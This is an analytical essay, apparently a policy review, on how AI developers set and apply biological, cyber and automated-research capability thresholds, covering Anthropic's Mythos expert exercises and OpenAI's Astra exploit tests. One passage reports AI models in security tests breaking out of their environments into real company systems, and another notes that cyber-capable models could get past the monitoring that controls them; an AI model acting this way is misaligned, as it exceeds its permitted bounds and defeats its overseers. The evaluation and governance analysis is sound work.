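The decision therefore depended on what people found when they worked with the model. In one exercise, specialists in biology and chemistry used the model to develop harmful scenarios and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare and crucial insights such as a world-leading expert might offer.

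The experts judged most of the scenarios they had developed with the model to be feasible. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with its own STEM Fellows, whose plans were judged only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. This suggests that the model's usefulness still depended on who was using it, but the two groups weren't matched, so the comparison doesn't measure how much expertise matters.

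Anthropic listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new.
- It accepted the user's way of framing a problem and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged it.
- It almost never invented a reference, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
- It gave guesses as if they were firm estimates and proposed plans that ignored the space or staff available.

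These weaknesses matter more for CB-2 than for a test of whether the model is useful. An expert can notice a misreported finding or an unrealistic plan and correct it. The hypothetical team in CB-2 has no such expert, which is why it turned to the model. Reviewers saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while users who didn't carried them forward.

An exercise run by the Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, gave more worrying results. It paired five PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat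 one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

That looks a lot like a model making scarce expertise unnecessary. The Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap, and Anthropic agreed. Still, the exercise does not show that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. The specialists had relevant doctorates, but nobody claimed that they were among the few hundred best in the world. Every team also had the model, whereas the threshold requires comparing generalists who have the model with a leading specialist who does not. And with only five teams, one unusually good or bad plan could have changed the result.

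### The expert exercise for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review by a writer who regularly analyses such documents, quotes the main results of a larger expert exercise.

This one had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Participants had 16 hours. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said the task would have been impossible in that time without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. For reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, their estimate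 had been 8.4 days.

At eight hours per working day, 15 days is 120 hours, more than seven times the length of the exercise. That would be a large saving, and nearly twice the work estimated for Opus 5.5. But the figure is the graders' estimate of how long the work would take, since nobody did it without the model.

By "impossible", the participants meant that they could not have finished in 16 hours. If the graders' 15-day estimate is right, people without the model could have produced similar reports in about three weeks. CB-2 is about expertise, and the exercise is better evidence that Mythos 5.2 saves time than that it supplies expertise a team could not otherwise obtain.

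The reports also scored low for feasibility, with none so far above 3 out of 10. The report with the best overall score came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Mythos 5.1 has much the same weaknesses.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision, though less strongly than they first appear to. Sixteen hours is a short time to plan a difficult research project, and a world-leading specialist working alone might also have scored 3. Anthropic could test this by giving such specialists the same task without the model and having the same graders mark their reports blind. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to the model's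 scientific ability.

### Would these models have crossed the old threshold?

Anthropic's last full assessment under the old wording was its February 2026 *Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

It would be hard to say the same of the Mythos models. Biologists rated Mythos 5.1 as saving an expert meaningful time, and generalists using it produced work that graders could not reliably tell from specialists' work. Most participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise said they could not have finished without the model. These models probably do significantly help teams with scientific training to plan difficult biological projects.

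The old threshold also required that the help extend to creating and deploying a weapon capable of damage far beyond COVID-19. The November exercise and the crop exercise had legitimate goals and ended with written plans. In the harmful scenarios for Mythos 5.1, experts rated most of the plans as feasible but did not test them, and the published ratings don't cover how much damage the plans could have caused. So the evidence does not establish that either model had crossed the old threshold.

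It doesn't rule it out either, and for CB-1 that has been enough for Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold. Had the company applied the same caution to the old CB-2, it would probably have had to treat the recent Mythos models as having crossed that threshold too. The new wording allows it to accept that the models are very useful to scientists and still point to specific ways they fall short of a leading expert. The company took that position in August. According to Webull, it did not go so far as to say in its report that the models could replace scarce expertise, and it again rated the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.

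The published evidence does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to keep a new model below it, though the timing raises that suspicion. The company had a good reason to change the old definition, because any strong research tool might meet it, and it lowered the level of harm required at the same time. Under the February policy, a model that crossed CB-2 would have needed protections at least as strong as the existing ones, over a wider range of uses. Anthropic did much of this in practice by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its weaker models, including limits on research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

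But declaring that a model had crossed CB-2 would have had other consequences. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 includes identifying the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and giving governments recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. Anthropic isn't bound by this, but the declaration would have made it much harder for the company to avoid saying whether it met the standard.

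### What result would count as crossing?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides largely on intuition.

The rating scale for Mythos 5.1 is part of an answer, since a 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. But Anthropic doesn't say how many experts would have to give a 4, or what it would conclude if one gave a 4 and another gave a 0. The three chemists disagreed almost that much. With so few reviewers, the choice of whom to ask could affect the outcome. Similarly, a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 for Mythos 5.2 is low, but Anthropic hasn't said whether a 5 or an 8 would change its conclusion.

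A model could reach a fixed pass mark just because the exercise turned out to be too easy. But without a fixed mark, each model can be a little better than the last and never seem different enough to count as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this is already happening. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' present weaknesses, and he doubts that Anthropic's methods will detect this in advance. Anthropic found that better prompts and software already reduce the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1, although its shortage of new ideas remained even with persistent effort. A model that falls short at release could therefore come closer to the threshold later without any change to the model itself.

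There is also little independent checking. Outside experts take part in the exercises, but Anthropic decides what their ratings mean. For Mythos 5.1, the company reported that METR's outside tests supported its conclusion about automated research. It reported no similar outside assessment of its conclusion about CB-2, although that conclusion depends more on personal judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it did not do so in August and argues that it should next time. A reviewer with access to the experts' full comments could check whether they support the four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The public can't do this from median ratings and summaries, and much of the detail would be too dangerous to publish.

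## Thresholds for cyber capability

Outsiders can check a claim about cyber capability more directly than a claim about CB-2. They can build a copy of a company's network, tell a model to break in, and see whether it does. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two versions of OpenAI's Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt they finished. OpenAI had already declared in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The evidence for cyber capability is stronger than the evidence for novel weapons capability, and much of the remaining doubt comes from the wording of the threshold.

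### High and Critical

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of attack through that flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no update protects against it yet. A hardened system has added protections to make it difficult to attack.

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

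A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- **The zero-day condition.** With suitable tools and no human intervention, the model can discover unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **The whole-attack condition.** Told only the general goal, the model can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish.

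Roughly, a High model multiplies the work of human attackers, while a Critical model can replace them. The distinction is not exact, because a High model may already automate some attacks from start to finish, but its targets are no more than reasonably well protected and its methods may be familiar. At High, a criminal gang that used to attack fifty badly maintained companies a year might use a model to attack a thousand. At Critical, one person could tell a model to shut down a well-defended power company, and the model would find an unknown flaw and carry out the attack.

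OpenAI considers novel attacks the most serious because they are rare and unpredictable. It also worries that a single person could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems.

A model that can break into other people's systems might also get past the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it, which would weaken the company's defences against every other risk. So for models that reach High in cyber capability, OpenAI requires both protection against misuse before release and protection against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. It has no equivalent internal requirement for models that reach High in biology.

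A 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they automated anything. The definition could cover such models, since it lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, but it doesn't specify how much help would be enough. The reviewer also thought Critical sounded "extremely high". OpenAI declared that a model had reached Critical less than a year and a half after publishing the definition.

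### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, and it gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It restricted work on the model while it gathered more evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model on 3 September.

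The best-known evidence is a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But the vulnerabilities were already public, and OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one.

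OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 high-severity vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computation. It also found and exploited two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find, so memory is a poor explanation for the whole result. Still, the main task was again to exploit flaws that someone else had discovered, while the zero-day condition requires the model to discover them itself.

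Other tests come closer to that condition. Some of the results below come from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for cyber capability.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software protections, nearly all by means of zero-days | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
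| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages | 59% average success | 27% average success |

Astra scored highest on tests of skills used in the intermediate steps of an attack. When it had to discover flaws itself, it succeeded on fewer than half the targets. That is still a large improvement, and an attacker doesn't need to succeed against every target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven in the top category, Elite.

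OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra the harder task of compromising a widely used browser and the core of an operating system through flaws nobody had reported. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They had Astra try the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

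These exercises are the best evidence for OpenAI's decision because they used real products to test the capability described in the zero-day condition. They covered two targets, and OpenAI ran and judged them itself. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and has withheld the details, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work.

### Release with restrictions

OpenAI allows a model at the Critical level to be released if its safeguards first reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

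The general public received a version that refuses more cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters check what gets past the model, and a monitoring system can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get an even stricter version.

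OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The company admitted that these measures would block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that this includes work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

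OpenAI tested the model with the access it gives approved defenders, so the benchmark results don't describe the version most people can use. Someone with an ordinary account would have to get past the safeguards to use the same capabilities. Testing with this access is the right way to judge a capability threshold, which concerns what the model can do. Whether the public version is dangerous depends on how well the safeguards work.

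### AISI's simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that its builders deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11,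 and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, with no human help. That cost would deter few attackers.

Some conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. The missing safeguards matter little here, for the same reason as in OpenAI's own tests. The extra access matters more, because gaining access is part of a real attack, and the published successes don't show how often the models would have succeeded without it.

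The absence of defenders may matter most. In a real company, an intruder skilled enough to reach its target can still set off an alarm on the way. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra's success rate was 100% at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at avoiding detection. This suggests a company with alert defenders would have a better chance against Astra than Zero Energy did, though the result is less reassuring for a company with nobody on duty overnight.

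Even with these limits, the test separated the models sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time. Both Astra models, the first of which OpenAI had rated Critical, succeeded in every run they completed. No public biology test separates models on either side of a threshold so clearly. AISI described the results as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

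### Did Astra meet the definition?

The answer depends on how strictly one reads a few words that OpenAI's framework does not define.

The word "many" is the most obvious ambiguity. OpenAI's experts watched Astra compromise two products, and Irregular found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra qualifies if "many" means several important kinds of software, but not if it means most well-protected systems, since it failed on more than 60% of the FrontierCyber challenges.

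The definition of "hardened" alone could reverse the decision. The browser that Astra finally compromised was the official public release with its normal protections, which many people would call hardened. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on what it called "fully hardened targets". A company that wanted to keep its model at High could have adopted Irregular's stricter standard and cited the same tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has only limited agreement on security best practices.

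A "critical system" might be one that runs a power station or a bank, or it might be any software that a great deal depends on, which would certainly include browsers and operating systems. OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems when it describes the harm it fears, and neither product in its expert exercises is one of those. But the people who run industrial systems also use browsers and operating systems, so an attack on something more important can start with a flaw in either.

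A smaller difficulty is how to interpret "without human intervention". In the browser exercise, people told Astra to try again after noticing that the first version lacked some protections. They gave no technical help, so it would be pedantic to say that Astra failed to meet the definition for this reason. But OpenAI's summary of its decision is looser than the definition. OpenAI says that Astra can do this work "without a person guiding each step", which would also be true of a model that needed expert advice twice a day.

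The crucial word in the whole-attack condition is "novel". A model that follows a path left open by a test's designers shows persistence more than originality. Zero Energy had no planned path, so the Astra models had to find their own, which makes AISI's result better evidence for this condition than success on The Last Ones would have been. But Zero Energy is one network, and repeating an attack on it 12 times shows reliability there without showing that the models would succeed elsewhere.

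OpenAI's decision was reasonable. On an ordinary reading of the threshold, Astra met the zero-day condition, and AISI's later test provides independent evidence that it met the whole-attack condition too. On the strictest reading, the evidence published in September fell short, and another developer could have chosen High in good faith based on the same results.

The meaning of "hardened" will also change over time. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 in its biology threshold, but gives no comparison date in its cyber thresholds. If defenders use AI to fix thousands of flaws, a model that can break into many hardened systems today might not be able to next year. A lower rating would then make sense even though the model had not changed. But a model that seems unable to break into today's best-protected systems may still be dangerous to the many organisations that run older ones.

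### Why cyber is different from biology

Evaluators can have a model carry out a cyberattack on a copy of the target, whereas nobody can test the whole path to a biological catastrophe. The laboratory trial of novices used harmless tasks that stood in for a few of the necessary skills, and the expert exercises for CB-2 ended with written plans. Because a model can carry out a cyberattack without physical work, the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it is much smaller than in biology. A novice who cannot judge the model's advice may still benefit if the model can do the work, detect its own mistakes and try again.

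These tests are harmless only if the model stays inside the test environment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords. When OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, it kept the test environment offline throughout.

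#### The benefit to defenders

The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and fix it. After Astra compromised the browser and the operating system, OpenAI asked it to write reports and fixes for the maintainers. Biological capability does not help defenders to a comparable degree. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic justified strict safeguards against help with weapons partly by arguing that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

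If a developer blocks all advanced cyber work when a model crosses a cyber capability threshold, it also withholds the model from people trying to protect hospitals and banks. If attackers can use a similar model from another developer, the restriction might leave defenders worse off. The usual answer is to give vetted defenders more access than the general public, as OpenAI did with Astra.

In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne already credits AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. He cites Linux, a widely used operating system, whose developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

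But Horne also expects attacks to rise, and his colleague Dave Chismon thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker can let a model try something risky on someone else's network, whereas a defender who does that may bring down their own. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect an organisation until someone has written a repair and the organisation has installed it. A hospital that updates its equipment twice a year can remain exposed for months after a repair is released.

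The benefit to defenders is a good reason to give trusted people early access to a model. It is a weaker reason to raise the threshold, because the benefit depends on what defenders do with the model and how quickly they do it. If a model crosses the threshold because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, its developer can still respond by giving trusted defenders access.

#### What happens in the real world

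People can also partly observe cyber attacks as they happen. They can count the flaws researchers record and the ones attackers exploit, but these totals are easy to misread. If the number of recorded flaws doubles in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers still exploit 1% of them, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000.

The number of exploited flaws would have doubled along with the number recorded, from 500 to 1,000, so the steady share could be falsely reassuring. The count would also exclude any flaws that attackers had found and kept to themselves, and attackers might still exploit some of the newly recorded ones later.

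Officials' accounts of the attacks themselves changed during the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | What officials and experts had observed |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Record numbers of repairs, without a comparable rise in attacks |
| 3 November | Still no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws found |
| 24 November | "A marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI |

The NCSC says in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) that none of the weaknesses involved were new, so the November change does not show that Critical models caused new kinds of attack. The agency attributes the lower cost of the attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is the danger that OpenAI's High threshold describes, in which people carry out familiar attacks faster and more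 often.

Counts of attacks and exploited flaws can show within months whether a developer's concern about the High threshold was justified. They are less useful for the Critical threshold, because a single attack on an electricity grid might cause more harm than a year of ordinary intrusions, and the monthly counts could look normal until it happened.

### How other companies define cyber thresholds

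The Frontier Model Forum found that two capabilities recur in its members' policies. One is significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum presents these as an emerging consensus, but its comparison of the policies in force in January 2026 shows that companies turn them into thresholds differently.

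| Company | What the model has to make possible |
|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person discovers new, high-value vulnerabilities and automates their exploitation |
| Google DeepMind | High-impact attacks cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them; or widespread economic damage through fraud |
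| Microsoft (Critical) | A low-skilled person finds and exploits major vulnerabilities more easily, or a well-funded expert carries out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| OpenAI (Critical) | The model finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets |

Astra would probably cross Amazon's threshold, because a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself should greatly help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject. It would probably also reach Microsoft's Critical threshold, which requires only meaningful help to a low-skilled attacker. Microsoft and OpenAI use the word "Critical" for thresholds of different difficulty, so a reader can't compare two models by their labels alone.

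Zero Energy resembles the corporate network in Meta's definition. Meta's example is a network with every available update installed and extra checks at login, and AISI's result would be strong evidence if Zero Energy met that standard. Meta's zero-day threshold is unusual because it depends on how quickly defenders act relative to attackers. A model that crosses it when software companies take months to repair a flaw could fall below it if they took hours.

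Google's cyber threshold, like its other misuse thresholds, depends on expected harm as well as capability, so a model's break-in to a simulated network is only part of the evidence needed to judge whether the model has reached it.

The Forum admits that its members have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help. It recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together but says nobody yet knows which combination should be enough. It also notes that most policies focus on unskilled attackers and barely cover highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. A state's hackers might improve by a smaller percentage than novices would, yet still use a model to reach a target that no novice would attempt.

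### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

The Forum's comparison also includes Anthropic's "Cyber Operations" entry, which covers a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. The entry comes from Anthropic's May 2025 policy and was never as firm as the company's thresholds for weapons. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said only that these capabilities "require significant investigation", as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reported.

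The current policy, version 3.4, has no row for cyber in its table of capabilities. The most likely explanation is that cyber capability also helps defenders. Anthropic gave the lack of such a benefit as a reason for strict safeguards in biology, and that reason does not apply to cyber. This is an inference from how the company justified its other thresholds. The benefit to defenders explains why Anthropic might want a different response to cyber capability, but not why the policy has no cyber threshold at all, since OpenAI accepts the same argument and has two.

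In practice, Anthropic governs cyber capability through decisions about individual products. The main example is the difference in safeguards between the public Fable models and the Mythos versions for vetted organisations. Anthropic's policy also covers part of the danger through its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which would apply to a model that attacked systems on its own initiative but not to one that helped a criminal do the same thing.

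Deciding product by product lets Anthropic strengthen its safeguards gradually as a model improves, without first settling what "hardened" means, and respond quickly to a new kind of attack. But Anthropic can loosen the safeguards just as easily, and outsiders have no published threshold for judging the change. Although OpenAI's definition is vague, it led the company to announce in August that it might have a problem and to explain its conclusion in September.

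AISI expects to test leading models from other developers. If a Mythos model broke into Zero Energy in every run, the result would be as serious as it was for Astra. Anthropic might well tighten access, but no cyber threshold in its policy would require it to.

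## Thresholds for autonomy and automated AI research

A model's autonomy is the amount of work it can complete by itself, choosing its own steps and correcting its own mistakes. Autonomy is separate from knowledge. A model could answer every question on a virology test and still fail at a week-long project because it loses track of the plan or misses an early mistake. A model with less knowledge might finish the project if it can look things up, try again and keep going for days.

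Autonomy matters to the biological and cyber thresholds because it reduces the skilled human work an attack requires. If a model can only give advice, someone has to understand it and act on it, which many novices in the laboratory trial struggled to do. If the model can also analyse results and plan the next experiment unsupervised, a group needs fewer trained people, although a person or a machine still has to do the physical work. In cyber security, where Astra broke into a simulated network unaided, an attacker may need no skilled people.

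Anthropic sets a threshold for one use of autonomy, AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that automating this research could speed up AI progress so much that the dangers behind all its other thresholds "develop very quickly". For example, a developer might need a year to build a safeguard that it expects to need in two years. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the danger arrives in one year and the developer has no time to spare.

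### Why replication became a checkpoint

Anthropic's first autonomy threshold concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain the money or computing power to keep running, and adapt when something goes wrong. Under the 2023 policy, early signs of this ability were enough to classify a model as ASL-3, which required stronger safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but reaching the checkpoint would not automatically make the stronger safeguards compulsory, as reaching the old threshold had.

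Anthropic regarded this level of autonomy as a step towards dangerous abilities, such as greatly accelerating AI research or escaping human control, and not as dangerous enough in itself. The distinction is sensible because many programmers can rent a server and copy files to it, and a model that can do the same is a serious threat only if it can then do harm or resist being shut down. The same revision introduced a threshold for AI research, which is closer to the harm Anthropic feared but harder to test. Testers can check fairly easily whether a model can finish an afternoon's programming, but they have much more trouble establishing whether AI is speeding up a whole company's research.

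### Two routes to the present threshold

In principle, the automated AI research threshold covers research in any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and their effects are easier to measure. A company can cross the threshold in either of two ways.

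The replacement route requires models that could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times what those staff cost. If the staff cost $200 million a year, models that could do the same work for $1 billion a year would qualify. Anthropic has not reached this point. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's research in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

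Anthropic can also cross the threshold through acceleration, even if models replace nobody. Three conditions must hold: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. More staff or computing power would not count as automation.

"Double the rate" means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year train with three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. A company progressing at double the rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than the 18-fold increase that comes from doubling 9.

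#### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this reasoning further with a simple economic model. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster doesn't speed up discovery by the same amount. In the model, labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the rate of algorithmic progress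 and nine times as fast to triple it.

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when they work faster. Cotra therefore estimates that after several months of doubled progress, each researcher would need to do about ten days' work in a day to maintain that pace. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

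These figures depend heavily on the model. If computing power for experiments matters less than Cotra assumes, a smaller speed-up would be enough. Other evidence suggests the speed-up is already large, but can't confirm that it is tenfold. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding tools alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

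A company can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold by asking researchers how much faster they think they work. Even if everyone correctly reports working twice as fast, overall progress may have sped up by much less than that.

### The April and July rewordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, distinguished doubled progress from doubled productivity and included the example of 9 and 81. It compared the current rate of progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research.

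Under that comparison, AI could count as having doubled progress even if progress had not sped up. Suppose progress has been ninefold every year and still is, but a chip shortage has stopped the growth in computing power, so without AI's help this year's progress would have been only threefold. A ninefold improvement is two years' progress at the threefold rate, so AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise. The April text called this route "dramatic acceleration", which suggests that Anthropic did not mean to include such a case.

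On 8 July, Anthropic added a second comparison, which requires progress to be twice the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Constant progress can't meet this condition, even if progress would otherwise have slowed. Since July, greater acceleration has also had to seem likely, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

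Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. The added comparison fits the danger that Anthropic describes, because a society facing the same yearly progress as before has as much time to prepare. The comparison also prevents a temporary slump from making ordinary progress look fast. But in the example, AI is already responsible for half the progress, and the chip shortage is hiding its effect. If computing power started growing threefold again while AI's contribution stayed the same, yearly progress would jump from ninefold to 27-fold. Under the July wording, there would be no warning of that jump unless Anthropic expected it.

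### METR's criticism of the earlier case

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse choice of answers. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not published its other evidence, which included internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

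METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. METR accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

A more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. If models make researchers several times faster, AI progress can become dangerously fast while people still direct all the work. A company that checks only whether models can replace its staff would miss this. By the autumn, the dispute about Anthropic's models had moved to this kind of acceleration.

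### METR's assessment of November 2026

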